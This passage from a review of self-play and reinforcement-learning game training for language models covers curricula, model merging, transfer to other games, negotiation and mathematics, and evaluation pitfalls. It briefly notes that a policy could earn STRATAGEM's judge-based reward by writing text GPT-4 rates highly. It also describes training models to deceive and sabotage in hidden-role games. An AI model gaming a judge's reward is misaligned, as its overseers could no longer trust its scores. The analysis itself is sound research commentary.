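MAGE's win rates therefore don't show that its policy recognises what kind of opponent it is facing. Asking the policy to forecast each opponent's next move after one, two and three games would be a more direct test. Adding a separate reward for accurate forecasts may not solve this, because the policy trained with that reward in GameTalk played poorly.

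### Imitation before reinforcement learning

Training often starts with imitation so that the model learns the rules, the answer format and some reasonable strategy before it has to learn from wins. The hidden-role studies by Jiang and colleagues and by He and colleagues both follow this order.

Self-play can also start from a model that has never imitated game play, at least in simple games. Liu and colleagues compared imitation and self-play as alternatives. For imitation, they used 25,000 winning games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself. The average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash in the three training games rose from 18.2% to 39.1% with imitation and to 47.1% with self-play, so the gain from imitation was over two thirds of the gain from self-play. They don't report starting self-play from the imitation-trained model, which would be a natural next step.

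Training on more recorded games would probably not have closed the gap with self-play. Raising the number of games to 52,000 left the average on the reasoning tests at 39.7%, compared with 44.5% for self-play. Self-play tests a model's own moves in every game, while copying recorded moves gives it no feedback on which ones would fail against a better opponent.

Liu and colleagues also varied the order of training on games and mathematics. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone gave an average reasoning score of 46.0%. Adding games before mathematics gave 46.5%, and adding them afterwards gave 47.9%. The advantage of playing games last is small, and the study doesn't show how much these two-stage results vary between runs. Both combinations also involved more training than mathematics alone, so the extra updates may explain part of the gain.

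### Self-play as an automatic curriculum

In self-play, the policy plays against copies of itself, so its opponent is never far too strong or too weak. If the policy wins with probability $w$ and there are no draws, a result of +1 or −1 has a variance of $4w(1-w)$. This is 1 at a win rate of 50% and 0.19 at 5% or 95%, where most games end as expected and the policy learns little from them. Self-play keeps the variance high without anyone having to choose harder opponents.

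Evenly matched players don't necessarily get better, since they may keep cycling through strategies that beat one another, as in rock, paper, scissors. Self-play also only matches the opponent's strength to the model's, and doesn't determine which games to practise or how long to spend on each.

### Grouping games and merging models

A model that trains on many games at once may spend most of its updates on the easy ones, because it wins those sooner. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Divide-Fuse-Conquer* by training on groups of similar games and combining the results. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 18 TextArena environments, many of them easier or harder versions of the same game.

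They divided the environments according to whether games always start from the same position and whether the original model could win at all. This produced four groups:

1. Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that always starts the same way and that the model never solved.
2. Connect Four and tic-tac-toe, which also start the same way but which it sometimes won.
3. Liar's Dice, which starts with random dice and which it never won.
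4. Poker, negotiation, number guessing and a deception game, which have varied starts and which it sometimes won.

The researchers trained a separate model on each group. They then averaged the weights of the first two models and trained the merged model on both groups. Next they averaged this model with the third group's model and trained the result on all three groups, then did the same with the fourth. Without the training between merges, the final average would give the first two models a weight of one eighth each, the third a quarter and the fourth a half.

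Within a group, the number of starting positions sampled from a game depends on its recent win rate $w$:

$$W=0.2\max(0.1,\,1-w)+0.8\,w(1-w)$$

The weight is 0.2 for a game the policy never wins, peaks at about 0.31 for one it wins 37.5% of the time, and falls to 0.02 for one it always wins. Practice therefore shifts towards games that are difficult but winnable, without dropping the others completely.

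After each stage, the model played 20 games in every environment, alone in the puzzles and against the original model in two-player games.

| Stage | Wins in 360 games |
|---|---|
| Original model | 148 |
| Merge two groups | 180 |
| Train on two groups | 218 |
| Merge three groups | 196 |
| Train on three groups | 232 |
| Merge four groups | 210 |
| Train on four groups | 257 |

The second and third merges each reduced the number of wins by 22, but further training more than made up the loss. Averaging the weights therefore gives a usable starting point, but doesn't preserve everything the separate models have learned.

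Most of the improvement came from a few kinds of game. The model's wins rose from 0 to 40 in Tower of Hanoi, from 38 to 75 in Connect Four and tic-tac-toe, and from 0 to 19 in Liar's Dice. The method did little for the games that depend most on reading or persuading another player. In the nine versions of poker, negotiation and the deception game, wins rose only from 81 to 85 out of 180.

Even some of the larger gains are uncertain. The trained model won 19 games of Liar's Dice against the original model and lost 1, but in another set of 20 games, Zhang and colleagues report 8 wins, 11 draws and 1 loss.

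Random moves during training also helped in games with a fixed starting position. In Connect Four, the policy always lost to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first, but learned to win when the trainer occasionally replaced the policy's chosen move with a random one. This fits Patwa's explanation that a policy learns less when its games keep reaching the same positions.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method learned faster and reached higher win rates than training on all the games together. But their method requires four training runs and three more after the merges, while joint training had only one, so part of the advantage may come from the extra training rather than the grouping.

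With fewer games, joint training can work well without merging. In SPIRAL, one model trained on three games had an average win rate of 47.1% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three specialists, each trained on a single game for as many updates as the joint model, averaged 48.1% on their own games. The joint model almost matched them with a third of their combined training, so grouping and merging are probably worth the extra training only when there are more games or the games are more varied.

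## Whether the gains carry over to other games, opponents and tasks

Researchers usually train language models on games such as Kuhn Poker in the hope that the models will learn something useful elsewhere. They test this by giving the trained model a larger version of a game it practised, a different game, an opponent it has never played, or a task that isn't a game. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A higher score doesn't always mean better strategy, because untrained models lose many games by giving unreadable, illegal or overlong answers, and training can raise the score just by reducing these.

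### Larger versions of the training games

Yuan and colleagues paired each of MARSHAL's training games with a larger, related game. Connect Four has a 6×7 board, Leduc Hold'em adds cards and a second betting round to Kuhn Poker, and Simple Hanabi has more colours and bigger hands than Mini Hanabi. The table gives scores on their scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the two seats. The scores for the untrained Qwen3-4B were calculated from the raw results in their appendix.

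| Training | Connect Four | Leduc Hold'em | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 38.2 | 13.9 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 22.8 | 43.0 | 29.8 |
| Kuhn Poker | 20.2 | 63.0 | 29.4 |
| Mini Hanabi | 16.3 | 46.2 | 33.9 |
| All three games | 20.0 | 54.6 | 36.8 |

At each game, the specialist that had practised the smaller version did best of the three. The model trained on all three games gained 22.9 points in Simple Hanabi, going from 0.8 to 2.2 out of a possible 6. Yuan and colleagues also report that it improved by 28.7 points in Leduc Hold'em, but in the raw results that figure is its lead over a model trained with SPIRAL, which scored 25.9. The model trained on all three games gained 16.4 points over the untrained model.

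Even that gain could be due to chance. Against a near-equilibrium player, the model lost 0.49 chips a hand, compared with 0.66 before training. If results vary as much from hand to hand as they do between equilibrium players, the standard error of this difference is about 0.11 chips, even with 1,000 hands in each seat. The poker specialist lost 0.39 chips a hand, which is better evidence of improvement. An equilibrium player would break even over the two seats, so both models still play Leduc badly.

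The same training raised the larger Qwen3-8B from 7.3 to 53.9 in Leduc and from 4.6 to 37.3 in Simple Hanabi. It started far below the 4-billion-parameter model but finished level with it. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to be so much worse at poker itself, so it probably lost many hands through overlong or badly formatted answers, which training corrected.

### Different games

Practice at an unrelated game helped too. Training on tic-tac-toe or Kuhn Poker alone produced over three quarters of the gain in Simple Hanabi that came from training on Mini Hanabi. Players don't learn to give or interpret hints in either game, so something more general must have improved, perhaps the ability to finish an answer in time. The model trained on tic-tac-toe still lost 14.3% of its Simple Hanabi games to overlong responses. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reward for brevity, it lost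 27.3% of them this way, and its score fell from 29.8 to 20.1.

This kind of transfer seems unreliable, however. A model trained on both tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker scored 11.5 in Simple Hanabi and 30.0 in Leduc, below the untrained model in both. Training on either game alone helped, so it is hard to explain why training on both would hurt unless results vary a lot between training runs.

Liu and colleagues tested whether specific skills carry over to new games. They trained three models on one game each, expecting tic-tac-toe to teach spatial reasoning, Kuhn Poker to teach probability and Simple Negotiation to teach strategy. The new games for these skills were Snake, Pig Dice and a persuasion game called Truth and Deception, respectively. When the three models played each other, each won most often at the new game that matched its training. The table shows their win rates against Gemini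 2.0 Flash.

| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 28.1% | 97.6% | 79.9% |
| Kuhn Poker specialist | 27.7% | 98.8% | 81.6% |
| Negotiation specialist | 26.4% | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |

The specialists rank in the expected order in every column but differ by at most three points. The game a model practised therefore made almost no difference to its results against this opponent.

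The Pig Dice results are also weak evidence of skill at reasoning about probability. A player rolls a die as often as it likes and adds up the points, but loses the points from that turn if it rolls a 1 before stopping. Luck should let any sensible player win fairly often, so a win rate above 97% against Gemini means that Gemini made some basic mistake, such as not stopping in time. The negotiation specialist beat Gemini in 98.6% of games but won only 1.1% against the other two specialists, so it presumably made a basic mistake too.

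Training on one game helped little with some of the others. In Kuhn Poker against Gemini, the tic-tac-toe specialist won 24.4% of its games and the negotiation specialist won 16.8%, both less than the 31.3% won by a program that moves at random.

### How much of the gain is legal play

Averaged over the three training games and three new ones, the base model won 18.7% of its games against Gemini, and the model trained by self-play on all three training games won 59.5%. The ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without this training, so the increase over the base model doesn't by itself show a large gain in strategy. Pig Dice accounts for 17 of the 41 percentage points that self-play added.

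The model trained by self-play averaged 71.8% in the new games, compared with 66.1% for the instruction-tuned model, but was slightly behind in the training games, at 47.1% to 49.1%. Self-play thus brought a base model to about the level that ordinary post-training reaches. The base model had done worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker, so much of the improvement must have come from giving readable, legal answers.

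A study of tic-tac-toe helps to separate legal moves from good ones. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on single positions, without an opponent. The models were rewarded for the right format, a legal move and, in the main experiments, a best move, which a program identified by searching the whole game.

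Nagar and Tan first checked whether the answer format explained the gain by forcing untrained models to fill in the required template. These models found a best move in 0.4% to 8.0% of positions, compared with 27% to 76% for the trained models, so they concluded that format was not the main cause.

But a correct template can still contain an illegal move. The table compares their best model with a player that picks legal moves at random.

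| Legal moves available | Best moves found at random | Best moves found by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 76.0% | 83.1% |
| Five or more | 39.2% | 63.6% |

The untrained models did far worse than random legal play, so most of their moves were probably illegal, perhaps because they struggled with the numbering (1 to 9 for X's moves, 10 to 18 for O's). More than half of the improvement therefore came from learning to name a legal move, and between 7 and 24 percentage points came from choosing well among the legal ones.

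Fewer invalid actions can't explain the gains in hidden-role games. He and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B by imitation, after which 0.6% of its actions in the three held-out games were malformed and its win rate was 39.7%. After 180 updates of reinforcement learning, the share of malformed actions had risen to 5.9%, but the win rate had also risen, to 54.4%.

### Reasoning or pattern use in tic-tac-toe

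Much of what the tic-tac-toe models had learned did not carry over when only the notation changed. Nagar and Tan's best model found an optimal move in 73% of positions described in words but in only 44% of positions drawn as a grid of characters. Replacing X and O with other symbols reduced performance less.

The model also made little use of symmetry. Rotating or mirroring a board rotates or mirrors the best move too, but the model chose corresponding moves only 56.7% of the time on boards whose symmetry group it had trained on, and 57.7% on boards from new groups. It seems to have treated each orientation as a separate problem, though it had not simply memorised positions, since it did almost as well overall on the new groups.

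Nagar and Tan then examined the model with probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal activity. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes for whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed scored 1 even before training. Probes for less obvious properties, such as whether a player must block, scored between 0.68 and 0.86, and training didn't raise those scores. Training did make the stage of the game much more prominent in the middle layers. They conclude that the model got better at using information already explicit in the prompt and did not acquire new strategic concepts.

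However, the probes read the network at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. A model that finds a threat by checking the lines one at a time in its response would not need to represent the threat beforehand. The drop with the grid notation is therefore stronger evidence of shallow learning than the probe results. The models were also small and trained on single positions, so larger models that play whole games may learn differently.

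### Unfamiliar opponents

Models trained by self-play are nearly always tested against unfamiliar opponents, so their gains already include transfer to new opponents. A model trained against one particular opponent has to be tested separately against others. For example, He and colleagues trained their model against Gemma-3-27B and also tested it against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played. The win rates below cover all six hidden-role games.

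| Side played | Opponent | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |
| Hidden | Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% | 63.9% |
| Hidden | Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

By update 180, the majority side had gained 16 to 17 points against both opponents, while the hidden side had gained 22.5 points against Gemma and none against Qwen. The majority's gains probably carried over better because it wins by sharing information and voting together, which depends mostly on its own members. A hidden player has to mislead the other side, and a trick that works on Gemma may not work on another model. Deception can still improve in ways that carry over, since imitation had raised the hidden side's win rate against Qwen from 26.7% to 37.5%.

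Every player on the majority's side was a copy of the policy, so the test doesn't show whether the policy can coordinate with unfamiliar teammates.

The gain was smaller when both the game and the opponent changed. In the held-out games against Qwen, the win rate rose 5.6 points, from 31.9% to 37.5%, compared with almost 15 points against Gemma.

He and colleagues also entered the model in a tournament of 17 competitive games against nine other models. Reinforcement learning raised its rating by 42 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 56% of games against the version from before this training. The improvement came from hidden-role games. Ratings in matrix games, bluffing games and social-strategy games didn't change significantly for any of the three model sizes. The smallest and largest models also improved at bargaining.

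### Longer training and held-out games

More training can improve a model at the games it practises and make it worse at others. Between updates 180 and 240, Qwen3-4B's win rate in the training games rose from 81.1% to 85.6%, while its win rate in the held-out games fell from 54.4% to 44.7%.

Nearly all of the decline came from two roles. In Resistance, whose spies secretly sabotage missions, the spies won 52 of 60 games at update 180 and 27 at update 240. In Chameleon, one player doesn't know the secret word but can still win after being caught by guessing it, and this player's wins fell from 58 to 40. These two roles won 43 fewer games, but total wins fell by only about 35, so the other roles combined improved slightly.

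The spies' role requires them to sabotage missions. They sabotaged 64% of missions after imitation training and 98% after 180 updates, but only 60% after 240. None of the training games includes such missions, so both the rise and the fall look like side effects of training on other games.

The checkpoint at update 180 probably overstates the benefit, because He and colleagues chose it for its held-out results (see the section on opponents) and a second run fell back to 38.1%. Ten runs with fewer games per update all ended above the imitation-trained model, by about 6 points on average. The 1.7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models gained 4 and 7 points. It is therefore more realistic to expect a gain of around 5 points than the main run's 15. Training on more games would probably help, as would choosing checkpoints on one set of unfamiliar games and reporting results on another.

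### Transfer between six kinds of negotiation

Bargaining tasks look more alike than tic-tac-toe and Hanabi, so skills might be expected to carry over more easily. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, tested this with a method called SocialRL. They trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in each of six settings:

- In Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo, two players divide items, such as camping supplies.
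- In Craigslist and Marketplace, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price.
- In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter agree on five terms of employment.
- In Calendar, an assistant arranges a meeting at a time its user prefers.

Each negotiation ended with a single reward between 0 and 1. Training used PPO, preceded by an imitation stage in the two price settings. The specialists averaged 0.619 in their own settings, up from 0.389 before training. GPT-5.1 also averaged 0.619, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.708.

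The table shows how much each specialist improved or worsened in every setting.

| Trained on | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | +0.073 | +0.015 | −0.036 | +0.002 | +0.069 | −0.024 |
| CaSiNo | +0.014 | +0.027 | −0.009 | −0.016 | +0.030 | −0.006 |
| Craigslist | −0.019 | +0.018 | +0.265 | −0.032 | −0.035 | +0.317 |
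| Job Interview | +0.027 | +0.035 | +0.010 | +0.115 | +0.072 | −0.013 |
| Calendar | +0.024 | −0.002 | −0.151 | −0.168 | +0.239 | −0.002 |
| Marketplace | −0.025 | −0.012 | +0.184 | −0.108 | −0.033 | +0.664 |

Training on either Craigslist or Marketplace haggling transferred well to the other, though the imitation stage may explain some of the gain. Craigslist training had a slightly negative average effect on the other four settings, so Hua and colleagues' description of it as the best source of transfer overall rests entirely on Marketplace. Excluding each specialist's own setting and the two price pairings, the average change over the remaining 28 combinations was −0.013. Learning one kind of negotiation therefore did not help with most others, and practice at arranging meetings made the model much worse at haggling and job interviews.

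#### Merging the specialists' skills

Hua and colleagues used this table to train one model for all six settings. They started with a model already trained to imitate Craigslist negotiations, then trained it in one setting after another. Calendar came first so that later stages could repair the damage it does. Craigslist came directly before Marketplace, and Job Interview came last because training in other settings tends to reduce performance on it. The resulting model averaged 0.627, compared with about 0.58 for a random order and 0.562 for a deliberately bad one.

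The merged model's average is slightly above the specialists' 0.619, but only because of Calendar, where it scored 0.742 and the specialist scored 0.540. It scored below the specialist in each of the other five settings. The model's Calendar score kept improving while it trained on dividing items, which is consistent with the gains in the table. The results support planning the training order, but with only one run per order, they don't show how much the order usually matters.

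Reusing the specialists as teachers takes fewer updates. The new model negotiates, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialist for that setting. Settings where the model has closed less of the gap to its teacher get more training time. This method gave an average of 0.597 after about 60 updates, while training in sequence can take up to 200 updates for each setting.

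### Mathematics and science questions

A surprising claim in this research is that playing simple games makes a model better at mathematics. Liu and colleagues tested five models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and other subjects. The table shows average scores before training, after imitating 25,000 winning games, and after self-play on the three training games.

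| Starting model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play raised the average scores of all five models and did better than imitation on each. But the three base models gained 8.0 to 10.5 points, while the instruction-tuned Llama gained 2.0 and the DeepSeek model, which had already trained on long reasoning, gained 1.4. A developer who starts from a model that has already had this kind of further training can therefore expect only a small gain.

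Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to habits of reasoning that carry over from games. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The habits became more common in games as mathematics scores rose, which fits their explanation. However, both could have increased during training without one causing the other, and case analysis is common in the mathematical text base models learn from.

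MARSHAL started from a Qwen3-4B that already reasoned at length, and its average on seven benchmarks rose only from 60.7% to 62.8%. Most of that gain came from AQUA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the score rose from 39.8% to 52.0%. Without AQUA, the average gain is about 0.4 points. The untrained model could evidently already do these questions, since it scored 80.7% on them when it debated copies of itself. The increase on AQUA therefore probably has more to do with how the model presented its answers than with mathematics.

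Success at other games also didn't predict success on these benchmarks. The model with the highest average, 65.9%, had trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed search program and had done worse than the self-play model at most other games. A model that scored zero in every game except Kuhn Poker still averaged 59.9%, almost as high as before training.

### Working in a team of models

Yuan and colleagues focused more on whether games teach models to work with other models. They tested this in two existing systems. In MAD, two debaters argue over an answer and a judge decides. In AutoGen, an assistant and a second agent discuss a problem until they settle on an answer. The table gives averages over the same seven benchmarks.

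| Model | MAD: before | MAD: after | AutoGen: before | AutoGen: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 76.0% | 79.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5% | 85.1% | 79.7% | 83.6% |

All four averages rose, by 2.6 to 3.9 points, which is more convincing than any single result. The largest individual gains come from small numbers of questions. The 4-billion-parameter model's 10-point gain on the AIME competition in AutoGen represents three more correct answers out of 30. In MAD, it gained 7.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, by answering 15 more of the 198 correctly, but working alone it answered nine fewer correctly than before training.

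An analysis of failed debates on GPQA-Diamond suggests that the model learned something about working with others. Failures such as ignoring another agent's input or drifting from the task fell by 11.5%, while basic problems such as formatting errors fell by about 7%.

There is weaker evidence that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for teamwork. The two competitive specialists did best in the debate system MAD, scoring 75.0% and 74.5%, compared with 73.7% for the Hanabi specialist. But in the cooperative AutoGen system, the poker and Hanabi specialists both averaged 81.5%.

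### Rewarding reasoning that should transfer

A win rewards every line of reasoning that led to it, including rules of thumb that are useless outside the game. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to favour the parts that might transfer. They kept SPIRAL's three games and its advantage for the game result, $A_{\text{game}}$, but changed it to

$$A=A_{\text{game}}\cdot\varphi+0.2\,\psi$$

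GPT-4 provides both new terms, but it scores only a sample of the games to limit cost. The rest get the average scores of their batch. The transferability score $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the reasoning uses general concepts, a clear structure and stated principles. The evolution score $\psi$ runs from −1 to 1 and is high if the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays coherent from turn to turn.

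Suppose a model wins two games with an advantage of +1 each. In one it relied on a saying about kings and queens, with $\varphi=0$, and in the other it listed the cases and computed expected values, with $\varphi=1$. If $\psi$ is zero, only the second game affects training. Losses are weighted the same way, so the model gets an advantage of −1 for losing after careful case analysis but no penalty for losing after following the saying. If general reasoning wins no more often than other reasoning, its rewards and penalties cancel out, and $\varphi$ doesn't make it more common. Only $\psi$ directly rewards a style of reasoning, and a policy can earn that reward by writing text that GPT-4 rates highly.

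Feng and colleagues report that a model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base scored 76% on MATH500, 60% on the AMC competition and 20% on AIME 2024. Its score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose by 10 points to 77.9%. Removing $\psi$ lowered eight of nine results, although the drops on AIME 2024 and AMC were only two and three problems, respectively.

They also found that STRATAGEM did much better than SPIRAL, but in their own rerun SPIRAL scored only 45% on AMC, below the base model's 50%. Liu and colleagues, using the same base model, reported SPIRAL scores of 78.2% on MATH500, 61.6% on AMC and 19.7% on AIME 2024, which are as good as STRATAGEM's. The two groups' tests differ in detail, but the results do not clearly show that judging the reasoning works better than rewarding the result alone.

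### Whether the models already had these abilities

All these gains may instead come from reinforcement learning drawing out abilities the model already had. He and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether this is what reinforcement learning does in general. The explanation fits the method, because a policy gradient can only reinforce responses that the model produces.

Several results fit it well. The gains in mathematics were large for base models and small for models whose earlier training had already brought out their reasoning. The probes in tic-tac-toe found no new concepts. In SocialRL, an even more direct example, PPO alone failed to improve the model at Craigslist because the untrained model hardly ever tried a low opening offer, so training had little to reinforce. Once the model had learned the tactic by imitation, PPO could improve it. The larger buyer described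 in the bargaining section learned to make low opening offers without imitation, so the obstacle depends on what a particular model tries.

Liu and colleagues argue against the simplest version of this explanation, in which any training on games would do. Their models trained against fixed opponents saw the same game and answer format as the self-play model but gained little or nothing on the reasoning tests. This shows that practice with the format isn't enough, but not that self-play taught new reasoning. Evenly matched games may just be better at drawing out reasoning the model already had.

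The hidden-role games offer better evidence of learning. If Qwen3-4B had already known how to play well, good instructions should have led it to do so. But the strategy guide that He and colleagues had GPT-5 write from records of its games added only 8 points to its win rate in the training games, compared with 48 from imitation and reinforcement learning. In the held-out games, the guide's gain of 4 points was too small to distinguish from chance. Better instructions might have narrowed the gap between the guide and training.

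An easy test for mathematics would be to count the problems that each model solves at least once in many attempts. This would begin to show whether self-play adds new ability or makes existing ability more dependable. A base model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. If self-play raises that rate to 20%, it has made an existing ability more dependable. If the base model fails in all of several hundred attempts and the trained model often succeeds, training has probably added something. Liu and colleagues already ran 32 attempts per problem on three mathematics competitions but reported only the average success rate.
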